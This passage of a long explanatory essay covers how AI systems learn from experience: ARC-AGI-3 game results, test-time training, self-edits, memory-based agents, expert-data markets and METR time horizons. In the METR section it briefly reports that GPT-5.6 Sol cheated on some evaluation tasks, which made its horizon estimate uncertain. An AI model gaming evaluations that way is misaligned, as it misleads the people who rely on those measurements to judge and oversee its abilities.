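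Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and used their moves to test the rules of those games. Success could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from this mistake on the second level, which required the real rule.

GPT-6 Astra wrote itself much better notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a code-like shorthand that the model made up for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One line listed, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms, with the target length for each. In effect, the model had written down a small world model and was using it to plan.

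With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected AI systems to need many more exploratory moves than people even once the systems could finish the games. Brute-force programs still do, but ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play within the human range of efficiency once they have learned how a game works, and tend to make no progress before then.

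If a model either understands a game or doesn't, with few cases in between, then the yearly trend from 8% to 63% mainly shows an increase in the number of games models can work out at all, rather than steadily quicker learning.

### Why the scores rose

One explanation is that models became better at working out unfamiliar rules from little experience. The standard-harness results support this, because the top score rose from 7.8% in July to 81.2% in November on games that were not public, with no hints from the harness. Better context management by outside software can't explain that rise, because the standard harness lacks it. Leaks are possible, since the games pass through the companies' servers during testing, but ARC Prize considers the risk small.

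Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The 25 public games show the format, and a developer could generate thousands more and train on them with reinforcement learning, as developers may have done with the grid puzzles. Google and Anthropic each passed 97% within ten weeks of OpenAI, which fits either a general advance or all three companies training on similar games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so memorising the public set would not be enough. But training on similar games could still teach a model habits that help in small grid games generally, such as trying each key once, watching what moves and looking for a counter that runs down.

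Some weaker models do well on the static grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Either skill with static puzzles is a poor guide to skill at exploration, or practice on puzzles raised these models' ARC-AGI-2 scores a lot.

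Whether such practice would make the gain less real depends on what a forecaster wants to know. In the notation used earlier, ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions n a system needs given the prior π it starts with. Training on thousands of similar games improves the prior, so the system needs fewer actions in the next game of that kind, but it may be no quicker in a chemistry laboratory.

Computation is another part of the explanation, because the score counts actions but not the reasoning between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted. A system that can reason at length between moves can work through ideas that a person would test by pressing a key. The human players also had little reason to limit their actions, since their bonus depended on finishing games, not on using few actions.

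Astra's results at different reasoning settings are hard to interpret. In the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the Provider Adapter, which lets the model remember what it has worked out, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning off. The high score with reasoning off isn't evidence that the model can play well with little computation, because that run cost $23,457, more than the $17,332 run at maximum effort.

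The offline competition, which limits entrants' hardware, provides better evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. It runs a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters. Each agent tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then records what it has confirmed or ruled out in files that persist beyond its context window. The system does not train any weights on the test games. However, Frieder built it for this contest and, for one of the selected entries, used reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent at work, so its performance partly reflects practice and design. The result does show that a good score no longer takes hundreds of dollars of computation per game.

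Software around the model can do some of the learning too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% this way, with their weights unchanged. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran Fable 5 on it and kept the better result. The final score therefore leaves out the actions in discarded attempts, which a comparison with a person's single try would need to include.

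Results on public games are also weak evidence of performance on new ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several scores near 100%, nearly all self-reported. Duke University researchers developed a harness on three of the public games. When ARC Prize Foundation tested it on other games, it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one and left it at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that hand-built strategies don't transfer. The result also shows that Opus 4.6, the March model, could read the frames and play well when the harness organised its memory, so some of the ability behind the later scores already existed at launch.

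Prior knowledge of pictures and games probably explains less of the rise. The models receive each frame as a grid of numbers in text, whereas people see coloured shapes, so any advantage from visual priors should favour people. The models already knew a lot about video games by spring 2026, and that knowledge did them more harm than good. By September, they may have become more willing to drop a familiar analogy that doesn't fit. In Bayesian terms, that would be better updating from the same prior, which is a gain in learning, but the companies have not published the training details that would confirm it.

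Models probably did get better at discovering rules, but practice on related tasks, cheap computation between moves and notes that preserve what they find also helped. How much of the gain came from practice rather than general ability matters most for tasks outside the benchmark, and no published test separates the two. ARC-AGI-3 can't because its games are small and deterministic, with a fixed goal that a person can usually reach within 20 minutes. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. The benchmark's successor, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

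This kind of learning also disappears when the context ends. A model that has worked out all the levels of a game starts the next conversation with the same weights it had before, and unless someone saved its notes, it has to discover the rules again.

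## Learning that changes the model during use

After a context ends, an agent can keep what it learned either in the model's weights or in files that later sessions load into the input. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes both with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the surrounding software stores, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for the latest experience. The rule U turns experience into changes to θ or s. Test-time training changes θ, while commercial agents mostly change only s. Thinking longer about a problem changes neither, unless the system saves something from its reasoning.

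### Training on a single puzzle

The best-known demonstration of test-time training in language models dates from 2024. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle comes with two to seven example pairs of grids. Their system handles each puzzle in five steps:

1. It holds back one example pair and uses the rest as demonstrations. Repeating this for each pair turns a puzzle with four pairs into four practice puzzles with known answers.
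2. It makes more practice puzzles, up to 250, by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and reordering the demonstrations.
3. It attaches a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix: W′ = W + BA. Gradient steps on A and B then make the right answers to the practice puzzles more likely.
4. It answers the real puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions, undoes each transformation and takes a vote.
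5. It discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

This method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. It brought another group's model to 53.0%. People averaged 60.2%. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one chip.

On a subset of 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 29 with the full method, but only 13 when the practice puzzles left out rotated and recoloured copies. It solved 22 when all the puzzles shared one adapter, probably because they look alike and pull the weights in conflicting directions.

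A handful of examples was enough only because Akyürek and colleagues had already trained the model on up to half a million presentations of synthetic ARC-style puzzles. The gain was smaller on a set of 27 reasoning tasks for which the model had no such preparation. There, training on ten examples per task raised the average score from 50.5% with ordinary in-context learning to 57.8%. On one task, evaluating Boolean expressions, the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

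Chollet and colleagues predicted in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. So far, commercial models have instead improved on such tasks mainly through long reasoning, including when they reached near-perfect ARC scores in late 2026.

### Moving a document into the weights

A model can also write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a short passage, had it list the passage's implications, and trained an adapter on the list. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it again.

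Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on the passage and implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better implications. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of implications. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each set and rewarded the set that led to the best answers. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with implications written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

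The same model understands these passages well when they are in its input, so gradient descent is a far less efficient way to absorb a single document than reading it in context. Gradient descent also needs many restatements of each fact to work at all. It is slow to optimise too, because each trial meant training and testing a copy of the model. A trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so 500 trials run one after another would take four to six hours.

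The model also forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, though its accuracy on them declined gradually and did not collapse. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. The same weights store many things, and a gradient step that improves performance on the latest material isn't computed to preserve what the model learned before. Mixing old material into each update helps, but someone then has to keep that material and train on it again. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages together, the model scored 43.8% across all of them.

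*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that such a "self-edit" could in principle be any code that improves the system, including changes to the software around the model. Current versions only specify training data and settings such as the learning rate.

Context distillation is a more direct way to move a document into weights. The original model, with weights θ₀, reads the document C and assigns probabilities to possible answers y to a question x. A copy that can't see the document trains to match those probabilities by minimising

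KL( p(y | C, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ) ),

averaged over many questions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method needs no human-written answers, but generating enough questions takes computation, and any part of the document that the questions miss may not reach the weights. Since the target is what the model already does with the document in view, the copy can save the cost of rereading but isn't trained to understand the document any better.

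### Reading as training

A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in 128,000 tokens of language in 48 waking hours. A standard transformer would need a great deal of computation to keep months of such experience in its context, because it compares every new token with all the earlier ones.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limited attention to the last 8,000 tokens and had the model store the rest in its weights. After each block of 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on how well it predicted that block:

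Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on block i and η is the step size. A 128,000-token book produces 128 updates. These updates change only the last quarter of the network's layers, and each of those layers also has a fixed part that preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare weights for this kind of updating. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights W₀ so that the model would perform well after the updates. They let the model update itself as it read each training text, then adjusted W₀ to reduce its average loss over the text. Calculating how W₀ affects the loss several updates later takes a lot of computation, and training on 8,000-token texts took 3.4 times as long as for a standard transformer.

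The resulting 3-billion-parameter model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and processed a 128,000-token context 2.7 times faster, but it was much worse at retrieving exact details. When the researchers hid a random identifier in a text of that length, the model retrieved it 3% of the time, compared with 64% for full attention. On an easier version with a pass key, the scores were 6% and 99%. An agent that needs an exact detail, such as last week's account number, would therefore be better off with a written note.

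Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea of separating quick and slow memory by treating a network as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. Fast-changing parts can adapt to the current text while slower ones hold older knowledge. The paper's design, Hope, improved continual learning and reasoning over long contexts, but the authors do not expect forgetting to disappear. They regard it as a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more.

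### Practising on one hard problem

Some systems use reinforcement learning at test time. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each test problem and trained on them before answering.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained an open model with about 120 billion parameters directly on the problem they wanted to solve. In each round, the model made 512 attempts, many of them starting from earlier solutions. A program scored the attempts, and the scores were used to update an adapter. Fifty rounds produced 25,600 attempts and cost about $500, or about two cents per attempt.

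Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The method therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 3, an attempt that scores one point higher than another gets about 20 times the weight. The rewards are continuous, which avoids the problem described earlier where a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing.

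The system beat the best known results on almost every problem the researchers tried. Its program for one type of graphics chip ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also lowered the bound on a mathematical problem posed by Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.01% in a programming contest.

This is inefficient per attempt, since no person would need 25,600 tries to improve at one problem. It works because a computer can score each attempt quickly. *CURIO* (2026) describes a later method of this kind and uses seven problems with the same form, where each attempt is a program with a time limit of 9 to 18 minutes.

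Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't try to make the trained model good at other problems or to preserve its other skills. A developer can keep the solution and throw the adapter away.

### Separating learning from search

A higher score after more computation doesn't show that a system learned anything. The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% on ARC came partly from voting over answers to rotated and flipped versions of each task, which doesn't change the model's weights. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that, in a similar system, voting raised accuracy 2.6-fold and test-time fine-tuning raised it a further threefold.

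The same question arises for the discovery problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave a frozen copy of their model the same 25,600 attempts, which controls well for the amount of sampling. But those attempts were independent, while the trained model could build on its earlier solutions. They also ran a search program that reuses solutions without changing weights, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before finishing. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the weights.

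A cleaner test looks at performance on the next problem. Suppose a system works through a series of related tasks while an identical system starts each one fresh, with the same time to think. Longer reasoning helps both, so any difference between their scores comes from what the first system kept. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn this into a percentage:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

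A system that scores 40 out of 100 fresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. Other benchmarks make similar comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses streams of 100 related subtasks in which agents write reusable skills, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures whether experience from one machine-learning research project helps an agent with the next.

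### How much agents gain from experience

Asawa and colleagues tested agents in six settings, including disease forecasting, poker and work on an unfamiliar codebase. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

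| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval of memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
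| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history usually worked at least as well as using memory-management software. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full history, and the margins of error are several points wide. Agents often kept mistaken early assumptions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing when conditions changed, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

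Each series had only tens of problems, which favours full history, a method that would not fit a year of work in the input. None of the systems changed its weights, so the results don't show whether test-time training would do better.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5% with full history. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with mystery puzzles, where an agent asks questions to uncover a hidden story. It compared an agent's score on a story after six solved mysteries with its score on the same story without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 44.4, but had gained only 2.8 points, which could be chance. Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1, the only clear gain among the five models.

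Models learn much more from a past problem when they see an explanation as well as the answer. In another part of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues gave models a solved mathematical problem and then a new one that needed the same computation. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing an explanation and code, but 6% after seeing only the earlier answer. All seven models tested did worse with only the answer, by 32 to 90 percentage points. Notes from another model helped in a similar way in the games described in the previous section. In real jobs, workers often see only the outcome, such as a lost customer or a failed product, and have to find the reason themselves.

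These tests mostly used models from the first half of 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 sequences of five assignments each, written by more than 50 professionals. In one sequence, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and documents the faults for customers. Notes and saved skills carry over between assignments and sequences, but the models' weights stay fixed.

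Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of the assignments and 23.3% of the full sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 33.2% of the assignments. To complete an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, and one failed assignment ends the sequence.

Those scores mix learning with existing skill. If an agent passed each assignment with the same probability p, it would complete p⁵ of the sequences. A completion rate of 23.3% gives p = 75%, and such an agent would pass (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5, or 45%, of all assignments. This is close to the actual 47.7%, so the headline results can be explained without any improvement from experience. But the later assignments are harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning.

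The scores above already include a second attempt. After a failed submission, the agent was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from correcting the current assignment, which would not make the agent better at the next one.

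### What deployed agents keep

According to *Continual Learning Exam*, products such as Claude Cowork and Codex store memories and skills using procedures their developers defined, though the agents have some freedom to choose what to keep. The model's weights normally stay the same for every customer until the developer releases a new version. What an agent learns in one office therefore stays in that office's files, unless the developer uses it in later training.

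Written memory has advantages over weight updates. An agent can write a note after a single experience and use it immediately, retrieve an exact figure from it, and correct or delete it without affecting anything else. Good notes can also make a very large difference, as in the software-engineering experiment by Gou and colleagues.

Keeping notes comes fairly close to learning on the job for facts, procedures and a customer's preferences. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of several plausible designs will cause trouble later. The agent must also identify what is worth recording, retrieve it when it matters and detect when it is out of date. An experienced employee does much of this without consulting notes. Patel regards the lack of on-the-job learning as a major obstacle to AGI, which is an argument about timelines.

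Weight updates might supply what notes lack, and the $500 discovery runs show that computation is no longer the main barrier for valuable problems. But a company would need to store and serve different weights for each customer, keep new lessons from damaging old ones, and repeat its safety tests as the model changed. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that after each interaction, an agent could write up what it learned and train on that text. But their own model lost earlier material even over a short series of passages. No published test has followed a frontier agent through months of real work while it updated its weights.

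## How competence grows without efficient learning

A commercial model usually has the same weights for every customer. This limits what it can learn while deployed, but it also means that a developer has to train each skill only once. Every copy of the model then has the skill, however many examples the training took.

### Spreading the cost of a skill

Suppose a developer spends F dollars teaching a model a skill. Customers use the skill r times a year, it stays current for T years, and running the model costs c dollars per use. The full cost per use is

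F/(r·T) + c.

If the skill costs $100 million to teach and customers use it a billion times, training adds ten cents to each use. A learning algorithm that needed ten times as much data might raise the training cost to $1 billion, or a dollar per use, which is still far less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time.

Training costs too much per use when r·T, the number of uses before the task changes, is small. If training costs $100 million, a task that comes up 1,000 times a year worldwide and stays the same for five years gives 5,000 uses, at $20,000 each. A company's own approval procedure may come up 100,000 times, but only inside that company, so training would cost $1,000 per use. T is shorter for fast-changing work. If a skill with a billion uses a year goes out of date every month, training adds $1.20 per use, which many customers would still pay. For the company's procedure,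 at 100,000 uses a year, monthly changes would raise the cost to $12,000 per use.

A toy model illustrates how much work is left out if developers train only the skills that earn back their training cost. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common comes up ten billion times while a trained model is in use, and each use of a trained skill is worth $10 more than it costs to run. If each skill costs $100 million to train, training pays for the 1,000 most common tasks, which make up 52% of all the work. If training became ten times cheaper, it would pay for 10,000 tasks, or 68% of the work, and another tenfold drop would raise that to 84%.

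Nobody knows the real distribution of tasks, and an AI system trained on 1,000 tasks will manage some that it wasn't trained on. But in this model, better sample efficiency makes almost no difference to common tasks and mainly determines how many of the rare ones a developer can afford to train for.

Developers also have to earn the money back before competitors copy the skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that the gap is short because competitors can get much of the benefit of a model's data by training on its public outputs, although they can't see its training tricks.

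### The trade in expert data

Developers buy the training data for many of these skills from outside companies. Patel suggests reading the job listings at Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit experts to produce this data. The listings include jobs for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. He estimates that each skill takes hundreds of these experts.

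Reinforcement learning can't entirely replace the experts who provide examples, because a model learns nothing from it when every attempt fails. Expert examples raise the success rate enough for the model to start learning from its own attempts.

Models practice in training environments, which are software copies of workplace tools with tasks and an automatic scorer. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an earlier essay by Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach AI skills such as navigating a web browser or making a financial model in Excel.

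Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects tens of billions soon. These are round numbers without a breakdown by company. If teaching a model one skill took 300 experts working 500 hours each at $100 an hour, the expert work would cost $15 million. A billion dollars would then cover the expert work for about 67 skills, excluding the cost of computation.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to write their knowledge down as rules. Now the specialists supply examples of their reasoning, and the model learns to imitate them. Millidge moved his timelines slightly later because a system that needs so much prepared material probably lacks the core learning ability of an AGI. That is a reasonable inference about how models learn, but it doesn't imply that their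 competence will stall, since a developer that buys dozens of skills a year will end the year with a more capable model.

### Measuring competence in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast competence has risen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

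P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which an agent has an even chance of success. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. With β = 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a regular employee might need much less time for the same work. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

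The table shows how the 50% horizon has risen. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which credits The Information.

| When METR reported it | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
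| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

GPT-5.6 Sol has three figures because it cheated on some tasks. Runs with cheating count as failures in the lowest figure, are left out of the middle one, and count as successes in the highest. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

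The old test suite was also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks in November. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which makes the work-week figure less certain than the early ones.

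The rise has been faster than at least one METR researcher expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or about one work week.

Estimates of the doubling time have also fallen. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023. The previous version of the task suite gave 165 days, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211, so changing the tasks lowered the estimate by a fifth. The latest figure, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

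The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, whose times would understate how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

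Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Recent progress may have been more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

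### A composite index

A second measure combines many benchmarks, which helps because developers' models soon reach the top of any single one. Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then choose the values that best fit 1,324 known scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Capability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

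These capability values predict METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85), and each extra unit multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. A gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means a doubling about every four months. Performance on METR's tasks has evidently risen along with performance on the wider collection of benchmarks.

Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of the index on a different scale. Its *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. These overall scores hide some specialisation. Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which the paper treats as weak evidence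 of what each company trains for. One would expect such differences if competence comes mostly from bought and generated data.

### Going beyond the teachers

With automatic checking, a model trained on expert examples can do better than the experts, because a program can reward correct answers that no person has written.

The 2026 discovery runs described in the previous section are a clear example of competence growing without efficient learning. An open model beat the best known results on most of the problems it practised. The runs were extraordinarily wasteful by the standard of human learning, but each failed attempt used few resources.

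The newest commercial models have also improved most clearly on checkable tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. It based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

### The biologist's slides

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to take a long time to do her job. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning, so "we could easily train for that".

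Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. A developer could train a model for that task, but the task is specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and next month the biologist will have another small task of the same kind. Suppose a custom classifier costs $20,000 to build, while showing a new colleague what to look for takes $200 of two people's time. Unless the laboratory has a huge number of slides, it should teach the colleague. Patel thinks people are valuable workers because employers don't need to build a training process for every small part of a job.

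A natural reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having each copy of a model learn it for each customer. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argues that most jobs also need a lot of company-specific knowledge, and that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement or context, many of them different from the day before.

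Learning in context could avoid the problem without a training run. The biologist could put a dozen labelled slides in a model's input at almost no cost, and the model might do well on the next one. The tests of accumulated experience in the previous section suggest this works only partly so far. The best agent in Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the available improvement, although that benchmark used models from early 2026 and had no task like hers.

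### Benchmark scores and useful work

If Patel is right, models should do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, and in late 2026 several organisations found that they did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

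METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did make some progress at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are too few such tasks to show much about the rate of improvement.

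The same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a work week on METR's suite.

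The gap looks larger at a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

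Those multiples depend heavily on the method. Naam, an author and investor, converts scores on the capability index into time horizons, so any error in the conversion affects the multiples. Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks employees give an agent may be impossible for anyone. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could shrink its measured horizon to minutes. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but its direction agrees with METR's own findings. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

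Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Time horizons therefore measure competence mainly where inefficient training succeeds most. Forecasters can rely on them for dangers with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, but they are a poor guide to work that depends on judgement.

### What may stay out of reach

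Patel expects models to take over predictable work first, as simpler software did with much of what bank tellers and travel agents used to do. He thinks jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day will take longer to automate. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He also cites robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, which shows the hardware can already do useful work, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to handle complex, open-ended tasks with it.

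One reader of Patel's December essay expects far fewer tasks to remain beyond AI's abilities. The reader accepts that AI might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, but points out that tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once. With 10,000 copies, a job that takes one person a year to learn would take the group about five weeks. The copies could also identify the skills customers need, build the training environments themselves and update the shared model, so the group would learn new jobs faster than people do even though each copy learned slowly.

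Learning through many copies requires a job that they can all practise at the same time. The reader's own exception is winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The method also works less well if the copies mostly see the same things. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth very little.

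The copies also need to find out whether they succeeded. They can tell within seconds that a program failed, but it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and adding copies doesn't shorten that wait.

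## What each variable does to timelines

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published a forecast that used the number of samples a model needs as one of its main inputs. The most closely watched forecasts of 2026 have no separate term for it. They extrapolate what AI systems can do, and the forecasters then adjust by hand in case slow learning holds the systems back.

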